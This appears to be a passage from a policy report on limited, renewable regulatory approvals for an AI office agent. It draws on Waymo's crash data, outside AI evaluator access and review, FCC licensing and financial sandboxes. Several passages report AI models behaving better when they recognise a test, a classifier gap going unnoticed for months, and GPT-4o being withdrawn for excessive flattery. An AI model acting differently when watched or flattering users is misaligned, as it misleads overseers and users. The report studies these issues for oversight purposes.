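Office workers lose files even without an AI agent. A lottery for places under the cap can show how many losses the agent adds. Suppose 20,000 people apply for 10,000 places. Over 90 days, 300 of the people with a place permanently lose a file, compared with 240 of those still waiting. Because places were assigned at random, the agent probably accounts for the difference of 60 people, although the plausible range is roughly 15 to 105.

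The regulator should compare everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, even if some winners never used the agent. People who choose to use it may handle more files than average, and so would lose more even without it. If only 6,000 winners used the agent, the 60 extra losses are about one per 100 users.

A lottery is poor at detecting rare harm. If 1 session in 1 million caused the loss of a file, 10,000 people with 18 million sessions between them would lose about 18 extra files. Against a background of 240 losses, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Investigators therefore have to trace individual losses and use the logs to work out whether the agent caused them. The lottery is still worth running because it measures the benefit well and can reveal common harms that nobody had thought to attribute to the agent.

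If colleagues share folders, one person's agent can delete another person's work, so the lottery should assign whole companies instead of individuals. Getting the same precision then takes more customers, because people at one company tend to have similar experiences.

Alternatively, every region or customer can get the agent, but on different dates. The effect is then

effect = change where the agent has arrived − change where it has not yet arrived

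Suppose losses in the first region rise from 80 to 100 a month after the agent is deployed. In a similar region that doesn't have the agent yet, they rise from 80 to 92 because of a faulty update to the storage software. The agent's effect is 20 − 12, or eight extra losses a month. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 20 to the agent.

The regulator should randomize the order in which regions receive the agent, since a developer might start where it expects the fewest problems. The regulator should also read the results before the last region receives the agent, because afterward there will be no region without it to compare against.

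When it is too late to withhold the system from a control group, the remaining option is a matched baseline, which compares activity that uses the system with similar activity that doesn't. This is the weakest of these designs because the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways. It can still produce convincing evidence if the difference in outcomes is large and the matching is careful.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

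The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a matched comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports the percentage differences below, and the approximate numbers of crashes are calculated from them.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
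|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every company operating automated vehicles. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

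Matching the human benchmark to the city where the cars operate makes a big difference. The benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 percent below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66 percent below the Phoenix one.

The comparison also has to use the same unit for Waymo and human drivers. A typical crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo therefore counts vehicles in crashes for both.

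NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would fall from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, so those comparisons don't depend on the estimate.

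*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US highway safety research institute IIHS, gives a partly independent check. IIHS decided for itself which crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police, but it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It found that Waymo vehicles crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. That figure is lower than Waymo's 82 percent, but it covers an earlier period and a broader set of crashes.

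Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Several gaps are clear from the method itself:

- **Deaths.** Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that nobody dies.
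- **Conditions.** The data leave out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day either.
- **Crashes without contact.** Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. Police data treat such vehicles the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a driver who swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a tree would not appear in it.
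- **Software versions.** The totals combine all of Waymo's software releases. A regulator deciding on the current version would want its results separately, even though they would be less precise.
- **Small samples.** Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have had none about 15 percent of the time by luck.

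Another common objection is that the human average includes old cars. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had a 92 percent lower rate of injury claims than the human average, and still a 90 percent lower rate than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The average also includes drunk drivers, whom Waymo can't exclude because it lacks the local mileage data to do so.

None of these gaps seems large enough to explain an 82 percent difference in injury crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong, but it would be much weaker support for an approval covering icy freeways.

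An AI regulator would find it hard to make the same comparison for office work, because states have recorded road crashes for decades but few companies record how often their employees delete the wrong file. Someone would have to collect that baseline before companies deploy the agent. The regulator would also need an equivalent of NHTSA's reporting rule, which makes Waymo's figures easier to trust because the company must legally report its crashes and anyone can recount them.

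### Correct for what could mislead the regulator

**Early users are often more careful than later ones.** Suppose large companies with good backups account for 90 percent of use in the trial and have 0.1 harmful sessions per million, while small businesses account for the rest and have 1 per million. The trial average is 0.19 per million. If small businesses later make up 70 percent of use, the average rises to 0.73, almost four times as high. Reporting results by type of customer allows the regulator to recalculate the average for the expected mix. This works only if the trial includes some customers of each type, so the regulator should reserve places for ordinary applicants.

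People who want to misuse the agent may wait until access is open to everyone, and no analysis of early users can correct for this. Testers paid to attack the agent can supply some of the missing evidence, and the regulator can require closer monitoring for the first weeks after each expansion. The regulator should not treat a low rate of misuse among vetted customers as evidence about unvetted users.

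**Models may behave better when they recognize a test.** Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In 21.7 percent of runs in another AISI test, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Evaluators can build tests from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the results with logs of actual use. This works for common situations, but there may be no real cases to compare with when testing how a model handles a rare opportunity to do great damage, and nobody has a complete remedy.

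**An absence of reports may mean that nobody noticed.** Planted incidents and the overlap between logs and reports help to estimate what people missed. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter for dangerous content) related to chemical and biological risks. A gap that long could outlast the office agent's 200-day approval. The developer could catch gaps sooner by testing each filter daily with harmless requests that it should block.

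**Better testing methods may later reveal abilities that the first tests missed.** The developer should keep the approved version so that evaluators can test it again at renewal with the latest tools. If they find a missed ability, the regulator learns how far to trust the original tests. Retesting will still miss abilities that nobody thinks to look for.

The developer holds the data, but it could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of its logs each day so that any later edits or deletions could be detected. The regulator could also demand random batches of the original logs. Neither measure would recover events that the developer never logged, so for those the regulator has to rely on reports from outsiders, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties for poor records.

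### Decide who gathers the evidence and who judges it

The developer has to gather most of the evidence because it runs the system. It should not be the only judge of that evidence, since it would lose money if renewal were refused. A regulator has the authority to judge but may lack the staff to examine millions of sessions. Outside evaluators can do some of that work if they get enough time and access.

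They often get little of either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They describe three levels of access:

1. Evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. This may be enough for a minor update.
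2. They also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information from the company. This suits a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
3. They get full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and receive comprehensive information. This suits cases where a deployment decision depends on the results.

A renewal is a deployment decision that depends on the results, so the highest level of access seems appropriate. Deeper access increases the risk that secrets leak, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

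An evaluator hired by the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the developer. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, but its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

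Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at frontier developers, and has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

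Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a financial auditor. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

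These are good reasons not to let a voluntary arrangement replace a regulator. The evaluators' work is still useful, since Anthropic found the transcripts behind its fourth incident while preparing material for METR. But unlike a bank under supervision, a developer in a voluntary arrangement can dismiss its evaluators when it dislikes their findings.

Secrecy is a further problem, even when assessors have good access. METR's first such assessment examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's judgment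 largely on trust.

For a limited approval, the regulator could choose the evaluator, pay it from a fee on all developers, and guarantee its access by law until the renewal decision. The evaluator would send the regulator an unredacted report and publish a version that marks each omission. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes some of this. Developers would still hire the evaluators, but governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access.

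### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why an evaluator should judge whether the risk is acceptable separately from whether the developer's evidence proves that it is. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (pursuing aims that their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

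Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

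The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's embedded team got wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

The reason for the favorable verdict affects how long an approval should last. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but limited capability protects only temporarily if capabilities keep growing at the pace METR has measured. A regulator that accepted limited capability as grounds for approval should therefore set both a short term and a capability limit.

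In November, METR's embedded assessment also had a mixed result on a different danger, the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold, the threshold can't trigger a refusal automatically. The regulator and developer should agree beforehand how to measure it and who decides in doubtful cases.

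Even with better rules for evaluators, some risks will be hard to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely better at safety tests. Cotra objects to relying on opaque expert judgment because nobody can develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. A regulator can set a numerical standard now for a harm such as lost files. For loss of control, it can ask the developer to state its argument clearly and publish as much of the evidence as possible, but the decision will still depend heavily on judgment.

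### What goes into the renewal file

Anthropic organizes its risk report around numbered claims and includes a section on limitations. A renewal file can follow the same pattern, with data from actual use under each claim. For the office agent, it would contain:

1. **The request:** the new term, cap and customer groups, and whether the developer met each condition of the last approval.
2. **The system:** a fingerprint of each model version, its tools and safeguards, and a dated list of updates.
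3. **The claims:** the standards agreed before the trial, with the date and reason for any later change.
4. **Exposure:** users, sessions and agent-hours for each month, version and type of customer.
5. **Serious harm:** all known incidents, the share of planted incidents that the search found, and an estimate of how many real ones it missed.
6. **Misuse:** attacks on real accounts, and a red-team report that states the attackers' skills, time, budget and access.
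7. **Unusual conditions:** every test run, including failures, and signs that the model recognized a test.
8. **Capability:** results of the same tests on the approved and current versions, and the best result that any outside tester achieved.
9. **Benefit:** the comparison with people still waiting, and survey answers from current and former users.
10. **Safeguard failures:** when each failure began, when someone noticed it, and what happened in between.
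11. **Gaps:** logs that nobody searched, groups missing from the trial, and risks that nobody could measure.
12. **The evaluator's report:** who chose and paid the evaluator, what it could see, what the developer redacted, and separate answers on whether the risk is acceptable and whether the file proves it.
13. **The developer's reply:** any disagreement with the evaluator, and the data the regulator needs to check both sides.

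## Renewing or ending an approval once people depend on it

A temporary approval can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because a regulator can find it hard to refuse renewal even with clear evidence against the product. By then the developer has borrowed money and hired staff because of the approval, customers have reorganized their work around the product, and officials have defended it in public.

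### How dependence builds up

A company that has spent heavily on a product can't recover the money if the approval ends, so it has a strong reason to fight a refusal to renew it. Users who rely on the product often join in. The people the product harms may be scattered, and each may have lost only a little. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

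An official who approved a product may be slow to conclude that the approval was a mistake, and so may be inclined to renew it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw reported a similar tendency among business students who decided how much money to give a struggling division of a company. Students who had chosen that division for funding earlier gave it more than students who had inherited someone else's choice.

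Each of these pressures would leave different signs in a regulator's records:

| Cause of lock-in | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Among products with similar safety records, regulators renew the expensive ones more often |
| Dependent users | Renewal becomes more likely as use grows, even if the safety record stays the same |
| Concentrated beneficiaries | Most submissions come from the developer and a few large customers, and almost none from people harmed |
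| Reluctance to admit error | Officials who granted the first approval renew more often than newcomers who see the same file |
| Cost of shutdown | Regulators refuse more often when a good replacement is available |

A regulator may be right to renew a flawed product that it should have stopped at the start, because people have come to depend on it. Suppose an office agent destroys files once in 100,000 sessions, at $5,000 each time. A user with 20 sessions a day then loses $365 a year on average. Switching to a safer agent costs the user $100 in the first month but $1,000 after a year, when more of the user's work depends on the old one. If the regulator refuses approval in the first month, the user recovers the switching cost in about 100 days. If it refuses after a year, that takes 2.7 years, by which time both agents will probably be obsolete.

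The number of users doesn't affect this result, because total harm and total switching costs both grow in proportion to it. If a system has ten times as many users, the regulator will hear far more complaints about a refusal to renew, but the case for renewal is no stronger unless the alternatives can't serve them all.

### Radio licenses are temporary in law

The US has long issued radio licenses with an end date. Under section 309(h) of the Communications Act of 1934, holders have no right to their frequencies after the license term, which is often 10 or 15 years for wireless services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licenses, still renews them routinely if holders have used their frequencies and followed the rules.

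Until 2017, dozens of wireless services had their own license renewal requirements. Some combined a vague standard with clearer conditions that guaranteed renewal (CommLawBlog, 2017). The FCC's *Uniform License Renewal, Discontinuance of Operation, and Geographic Partitioning and Spectrum Disaggregation* (2017) replaced these requirements with one standard. Under the current rule, *Application for renewal of authorization* (eCFR), a license holder must show that it provided service during the term and still does, or that it used the frequencies for its own communications.

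A phone company can usually meet the standard by certifying that it built the network its license required, has kept service at that level and has never permanently stopped providing it. In the 600 MHz band, for example, a company must cover 40 percent of the people in its area within six years and 75 percent within twelve. A company that can't certify this must describe its service in detail, including the number of subscribers, any interruptions and its coverage of rural areas. If the FCC refuses renewal, the spectrum normally returns to the agency, which can auction it.

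The FCC rarely refuses to renew a wireless license. It expected more than 675,000 renewal applications over ten years, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Overhauls Renewals for Wireless Radio Services*, while its budget and staff appeared to be shrinking. At about 270 applications every working day, the agency has to accept most certifications without investigating them. Many licenses also end automatically before renewal if the holder misses a construction deadline, so the refusal rate understates how often companies lose spectrum.

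Television stations once faced a tougher renewal test, in which a rival could apply for a station's license and the FCC would compare the two applicants. Existing stations almost always won. In a dispute over a Florida station, a federal appeals court found it odd that even the worst stations never seemed to need replacing. The FCC did refuse to renew RKO General's Boston license in 1980, but a court upheld the decision because the company had not been candid with the agency, rather than because of its programs. Congress ended these contests in 1996.

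A company at risk of losing its spectrum can still profit by selling it. In 2025 the FCC began reviewing whether EchoStar was meeting its construction obligations, and EchoStar then agreed to sell spectrum to SpaceX. The FCC approved the transfer of about 65 megahertz in May 2026, in a deal worth $17 billion, according to Space Commerce Week's *The FCC Rewrites the Rulebook on Direct-to-Device* (2026). SpaceX would be unlikely to have paid that much if it expected to lose the spectrum when the licenses expired. An AI regulator could prevent similar sales by making approvals non-transferable.

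### The case for letting companies expect renewal

Without some expectation of renewal, companies would build fewer networks. Suppose a network costs $1 billion and earns $130 million a year, and investors discount future income at 8 percent. Ten years of income are worth about $872 million today, less than the network costs, while twenty years are worth about $1,276 million. Investors will therefore build only if they think renewal is at least 32 percent likely.

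License holders need more assurance of renewal as the end date approaches. With two years left, an upgrade that costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year brings in only $36 million, after discounting, before the license expires. The upgrade is worth making only if renewal is at least 56 percent likely. An AI developer that doubts it will win renewal could also stop paying for safety fixes in the last few months of its approval.

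This is a strong argument for cell towers, which take years to pay for themselves. It is weaker for an AI product that its developer would replace within months anyway, and the developer can use the same data centers for other models. Customers may need more protection than the developer, since rebuilding their work around another model can cost them a lot.

The test for renewing radio licenses is also a poor model for judging safety. It depends mainly on whether a company used its license, because idle spectrum is a waste. If AI regulators renewed approvals on that basis, developers would have a reason to get as many people as possible to depend on a system before anyone knew whether it was safe.

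### Experimental radio licenses

The FCC also issues experimental licenses, which give the holder no right to a permanent license or to conduct a continuing activity. Under Part 5 of its rules, a conventional experimental license normally lasts two years, or up to five if the applicant justifies the longer term. The holder can renew it by showing a need, but the FCC can cancel it at any time without notice or a hearing.

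A company that tests a product on the public under these rules must tell participants that the service is temporary. After a market trial, it must also collect or disable the devices. These duties help prevent dependence, which is easier than withdrawing a service people already depend on.

But few companies will build a large service on an experimental license they could lose overnight, so these licenses can't show how a technology behaves when millions of people use it. Stage 1 of the office agent's trial could use a similar license, with customers who know that access may end. By stage 3, customers would probably need a firmer promise of access and a longer notice period.

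### SpaceX's second-generation satellites

The FCC has also used a volume cap that it raised in steps. SpaceX asked to launch 29,988 second-generation Starlink internet satellites. In December 2022, the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022) allowed some of them, and ExecutiveGov (2022) reports that the agency capped the number at 7,500 over concerns about space safety and debris.

The FCC also requires SpaceX to stop launching if its failed satellites add up to more than 100 object-years in orbit. Launches can resume only after the agency approves a new debris plan. One dead satellite that stays in orbit for a year counts as one object-year. According to Gizmodo, the FCC acknowledged that this measure was "new and untested" but wanted a clear benchmark for a constellation of unprecedented size.

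In January 2026, the FCC's *Authorization and Order* allowed another 7,500 satellites and put off a decision on the remaining 14,988. The evidence for the increase was mixed.

On debris, SpaceX had reported two satellites that failed and could no longer maneuver in the first year of the second generation, compared with six in the first year of reporting on the first generation. The FCC called the difference "stark" but said it was "not a perfect comparison", because SpaceX had already been flying and improving the older satellites for about two years when those reports began. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of each fleet. Even if a failure had been equally likely in either generation, chance would split eight failures at least this unevenly about 29 percent of the time.

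The evidence that SpaceX catches faults early was better. It releases satellites at a low altitude for testing, and any that fail there fall out of orbit within days. In 2023 it removed 20 second-generation satellites from further deployment after such tests. The FCC also judged that total failures were far below the 100 object-year limit.

But many of the new satellites would have an upgraded design that nobody had tested in orbit. The FCC accepted it partly because its dimensions stayed within limits the agency had reviewed in 2022. The satellites would also fly in lower orbits, where dead ones come down sooner. These are reasonable engineering arguments, but they aren't based on results from the new design.

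The FCC was more careful with radio interference. SpaceX wanted to exceed limits that protect satellites in higher, fixed positions, and submitted results from tests in five countries. The FCC let it exceed the limits only inside the United States, with no more overlapping beams than it had used in the tests. The permission lasts until the agency finishes revising the limits, and SpaceX must return to the old ones immediately if the FCC finds harmful interference. An AI regulator could allow a system to operate only under conditions that the developer has already tested.

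In its decision, the FCC also cited letters from a rural health charity, a county court clerk, Alaskan tribes, Oracle and the cruise company Carnival to show how much users valued Starlink. In a press release, the FCC (2026) explained the grant in terms of faster broadband, competition and American technology leadership, and did not mention satellite failures. This is consistent with users' dependence having influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove that the letters changed the outcome.

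The January decision seems to have involved some learning. The agency examined performance data, kept the stopping rule and held back nearly half of the satellites. But the only number it had set in advance was for stopping launches. It had never specified what failure rate would justify approving another 7,500 satellites, so it is hard to know what result would have led it to refuse.

Later approvals were much larger. In October 2026 the FCC approved a separate constellation of 15,000 satellites that connect directly to phones and other devices, according to SatNews (2026). In November it licensed up to one million satellites as data centers in orbit. SpaceX had applied for these on January 30, according to an FCC public notice (2026). According to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX has to launch one by November 2033, half by November 2038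 and all by November 2040.

The cap of one million satellites is 133 times the 2022 cap, but it overstates what SpaceX can do now. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, notes that the FCC accepted the debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers and that SpaceX plans to put nearly all of its satellites higher. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the license. If Canales is right, debris approval limits this constellation, and the cap has almost no effect.

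### Businesses, users and public services that depend on a model

A business that relies on one AI model adapts its instructions, software and checks to that model's behavior. Suppose a company has 300 automated tasks, and each takes four hours to adapt to another model and test. To finish those 1,200 hours of work within the four-week shutdown planned for the office agent, the company would need seven or eight people working on nothing else. If thousands of companies had to switch in the same month, they might not find enough people who could do it.

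Public services can find it even harder to switch systems. If a benefits office uses an agent to process claims, it can't stop paying people while it looks for a replacement. Buying a new system may take months, and the staff who used to process claims by hand may have left. A regulator could require such an office to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims without the agent. This would reduce the savings from using the agent, but otherwise the regulator might never be able to refuse renewal.

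Some users become attached to the model itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying customers. No new evidence about its safety had appeared in that time. OpenAI already had some reason for caution, because in April it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering.

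On its second attempt, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests from users. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Most people had been using newer models for months by then. Lawsuits had also alleged that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal users.

A company made these decisions, and it can reverse them more easily than a regulator could. But they suggest a regulator should measure how many people still use a system, instead of judging dependence from the volume of complaints. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. Those most attached to a model may also be the most vulnerable to its faults and to losing it, so they may need longer notice and some human support.

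### How limited approvals affect competitors

A cap on the leading company can help its rivals, but the cost of preparing a renewal file favors established developers. If each file costs $2 million, a developer with 20 million sessions under its cap pays 10 cents a session, while a newcomer limited to 2 million pays $1. The established developer also has years of logs to draw on. A regulator can reduce these advantages by charging fees in proportion to use and publishing test methods and baseline data.

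The satellite case suggests that established companies may welcome strict conditions. Two of SpaceX's rivals, Telesat and Amazon's Kuiper, asked the FCC to remove the 100 object-year rule from SpaceX's license. SpaceX did not ask for this and had supported applying the rule to other companies. Its rivals may have feared that the FCC would impose the rule on them too, when they had less experience and less data to show they could meet it.

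Rivals can still be useful critics because they have the expertise to find errors in a company's evidence. When the satellite operator SES disputed SpaceX's interference analysis, the FCC found that SpaceX had underestimated short-term interference and SES had overestimated it. But rivals have their own interests. The FCC set aside EchoStar's objection to SpaceX's use of certain frequencies partly because EchoStar was now selling them to SpaceX. Another operator had withdrawn its complaints after reaching an agreement with SpaceX. The FCC also noted that critics had not updated their 2022 arguments about satellite failures. A regulator therefore can't rely on competitors to make the case against renewal, and may need to pay independent experts to do it.

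### Countermeasures and what they cost

An approval can state that it creates no right to renewal. This should help the regulator in court, but the history of radio licensing suggests that it has little effect by itself. Ordinary radio licenses also give no right beyond their term, and the FCC still renews them routinely. The statement could also discourage investment. The regulator can reduce that risk by publishing what results would earn renewal, so that investors only have to worry about whether the product will achieve them.

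Exit plans make it cheaper to refuse renewal. In the earlier example, switching agents after a year cost $1,000. If the developer had to let customers export their instructions, records and settings in a standard format, the cost might fall to $200, and a refusal would pay for itself in under seven months instead of 2.7 years. Large customers could also test the plan by running part of their work on a backup system for one day each term. But they would have to pay for the backup, which would be of little use if it ran on the same faulty model.

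Another option is to have officials with no stake in the original approval decide on renewal. Staw's experiment suggests they would judge the evidence more impartially. In the satellite case, the full Commission set the first cap of 7,500, and a lower authority, the chief of its Space Bureau, doubled it. By then, companies' petitions asking the full Commission to reconsider the 2022 decision had been pending for three years. A separate renewal panel would need time to learn about each product, and after a few renewals it could become just as attached to its own decisions. Rotating its members would help, but the panel would lose some of their expertise.

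Published reasons let outsiders check whether the evidence supports a decision. They can criticize the FCC's comparison of two failures with six only because the agency published both numbers. An AI regulator should also explain what evidence would have led it to refuse. Writing this down takes staff time and gives companies more to challenge in court. Some of the evidence will be confidential, so the regulator may have to publish a summary and give the courts a complete version.

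Finally, the cap can fall automatically when evidence is late. Drug regulators have often had to choose between tolerating a stalled trial and withdrawing the drug, and legislatures have often extended expiring laws again. A gradual penalty makes it easier to act. In June 2026, the FCC waived a deadline for Amazon to have half of its 3,232 internet satellites in orbit, but attached a penalty to its spectrum rights, according to Canales in Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). Amazon kept its license, but had a reason to hurry because each month of delay meant another month of weaker rights.

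For the office agent in stage 2, the developer has to submit its study by day 140. The regulator could cut the daily limit of 220,000 sessions by 22,000 for each full week of delay. If the study still hadn't arrived by day 200, when the approval would end anyway, the limit would have fallen to 44,000, leaving only a fifth of the original use to shut down. Customers would bear part of the penalty for a delay they didn't cause, so the approval should require the developer to turn away new customers first and protect essential services until last. The developer might also rush out a poor study to stop the cuts, so the regulator should restore the limit only after checking that the study is complete.

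## Judging whether a trial scheme has taught the regulator anything

Most of the limited approvals discussed so far cover one company's product. Regulators also run standing schemes that admit several companies, relax some rules for them for a limited time, and promise to learn from the results. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial companies in 2016, and more than 50 countries now have one.

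### From entry to exit report

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company and a national authority first agree on a sandbox plan that states the objectives, methods, conditions and timetable. The authority then supervises the AI system's development and testing, which may include real-world tests. It can suspend the tests if it finds a significant risk that can't be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, the results and the lessons learned.

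A company in a trial scheme finds out what the law requires and whether its product works. The regulator can find out whether a rule it relaxed is still needed, or whether a kind of product is safe enough to approve. Most of the published evidence is about benefits to companies.

### What the UK funding study measured

The FCA admitted companies to its sandbox in groups, at different dates. In its 2017 review of the first year, it counted 146 applications for the first two groups. It accepted 50 of them, and 41 companies ran tests.

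*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses the staggered dates to compare changes in funding at companies that had entered the sandbox with changes at companies that had not. Entry increased the capital a company raised by 15 percent and its chance of raising any by 50 percent. If 20 in 100 similar companies would have raised money without entering, about 30 would do so after entering. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

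This is fairly good evidence that the sandbox helped companies, though a company may apply just when it is preparing to look for investors. The sandbox may also have helped those that did not take part. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports such positive externalities.

None of these results measures what the FCA learned. Investors may treat admission as a sign that the regulator trusts a company, in which case funding would rise even if the FCA never read the test results. A study of regulatory learning would look at the FCA's later decisions. It might count the rules that officials changed or deliberately kept because of a sandbox test, or check whether they judged similar products more accurately afterwards.

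### The EU's ledger pilot had little to study

A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a shared record that several computers keep synchronized. On March 23, 2023, the EU began a pilot that lets companies trade and settle securities on such ledgers with exemptions from some financial rules. Each permission lasts up to six years. Shares must be in companies worth less than €500 million, and bond issues must be below €1 billion. Participants can't add new securities if the total value would exceed €6 billion.

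The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which advises on the pilot, had to publish its first annual report by March 24, 2024, according to its *DLT Pilot Regime Implementation* (2024). No company had permission to operate by then. The first permission took effect in October 2024, almost 19 months after the pilot began.

When ESMA (2025) reviewed the pilot, it counted three participants up to May 31, 2025:

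| Participant | Permission began | Activity by May 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CSD Prague | October 2024 | Six share issues and one debt issue, worth €11.9 million in all |
| 21X | December 2024 | One debt issue of up to $500 million, on a system open for ten days |
| 360X | April 2025 | None yet |

CSD Prague had used about 0.2 percent of its €6 billion allowance, and its one debt issue was worth €401. 360X had asked for no exemptions, so even a busy year there could not show whether the exemptions were safe. Even if all eight issues went perfectly, regulators could rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent.

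The €6 billion cap didn't restrain CSD Prague, but it may have kept other companies out. Large financial companies stayed away because the caps were too small for them, according to Ledger Insights' *DLT Pilot Regime*. A company deciding whether to join has to consider how large its business could grow under the caps. Suppose a platform costs €20 million to build and earns 0.05 percent a year on the securities it holds. Even if it reaches the €6 billion cap on its first day, it will earn only €3 million a year, or €18 million before its permission expires. That is less than the platform cost to build, so the company would rationally stay out.

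Companies faced obstacles besides the caps. ESMA found that participants could not settle payments in central bank money and had no live connections to the main existing systems. 360X put its application on hold until it found a way to comply with a rule on where securities must be recorded. Companies that want the caps raised also have an interest in blaming them.

ESMA recommended writing the pilot permanently into law, removing the six-year limit and raising the caps. It admitted that it lacked evidence on the pilot's risks and effectiveness, and it had not formally assessed the impact of its proposals. Part of its argument was that a larger pilot would produce that evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed much looser limits, which the Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) summarizes:

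| | Current pilot | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total value when adding securities | €6 billion | €100 billion |
| Value at which a participant must start its transition plan | €9 billion | €150 billion |
| Eligible securities | Smaller shares, bonds and funds | All financial instruments |
| Length of permission | Six years | No limit |
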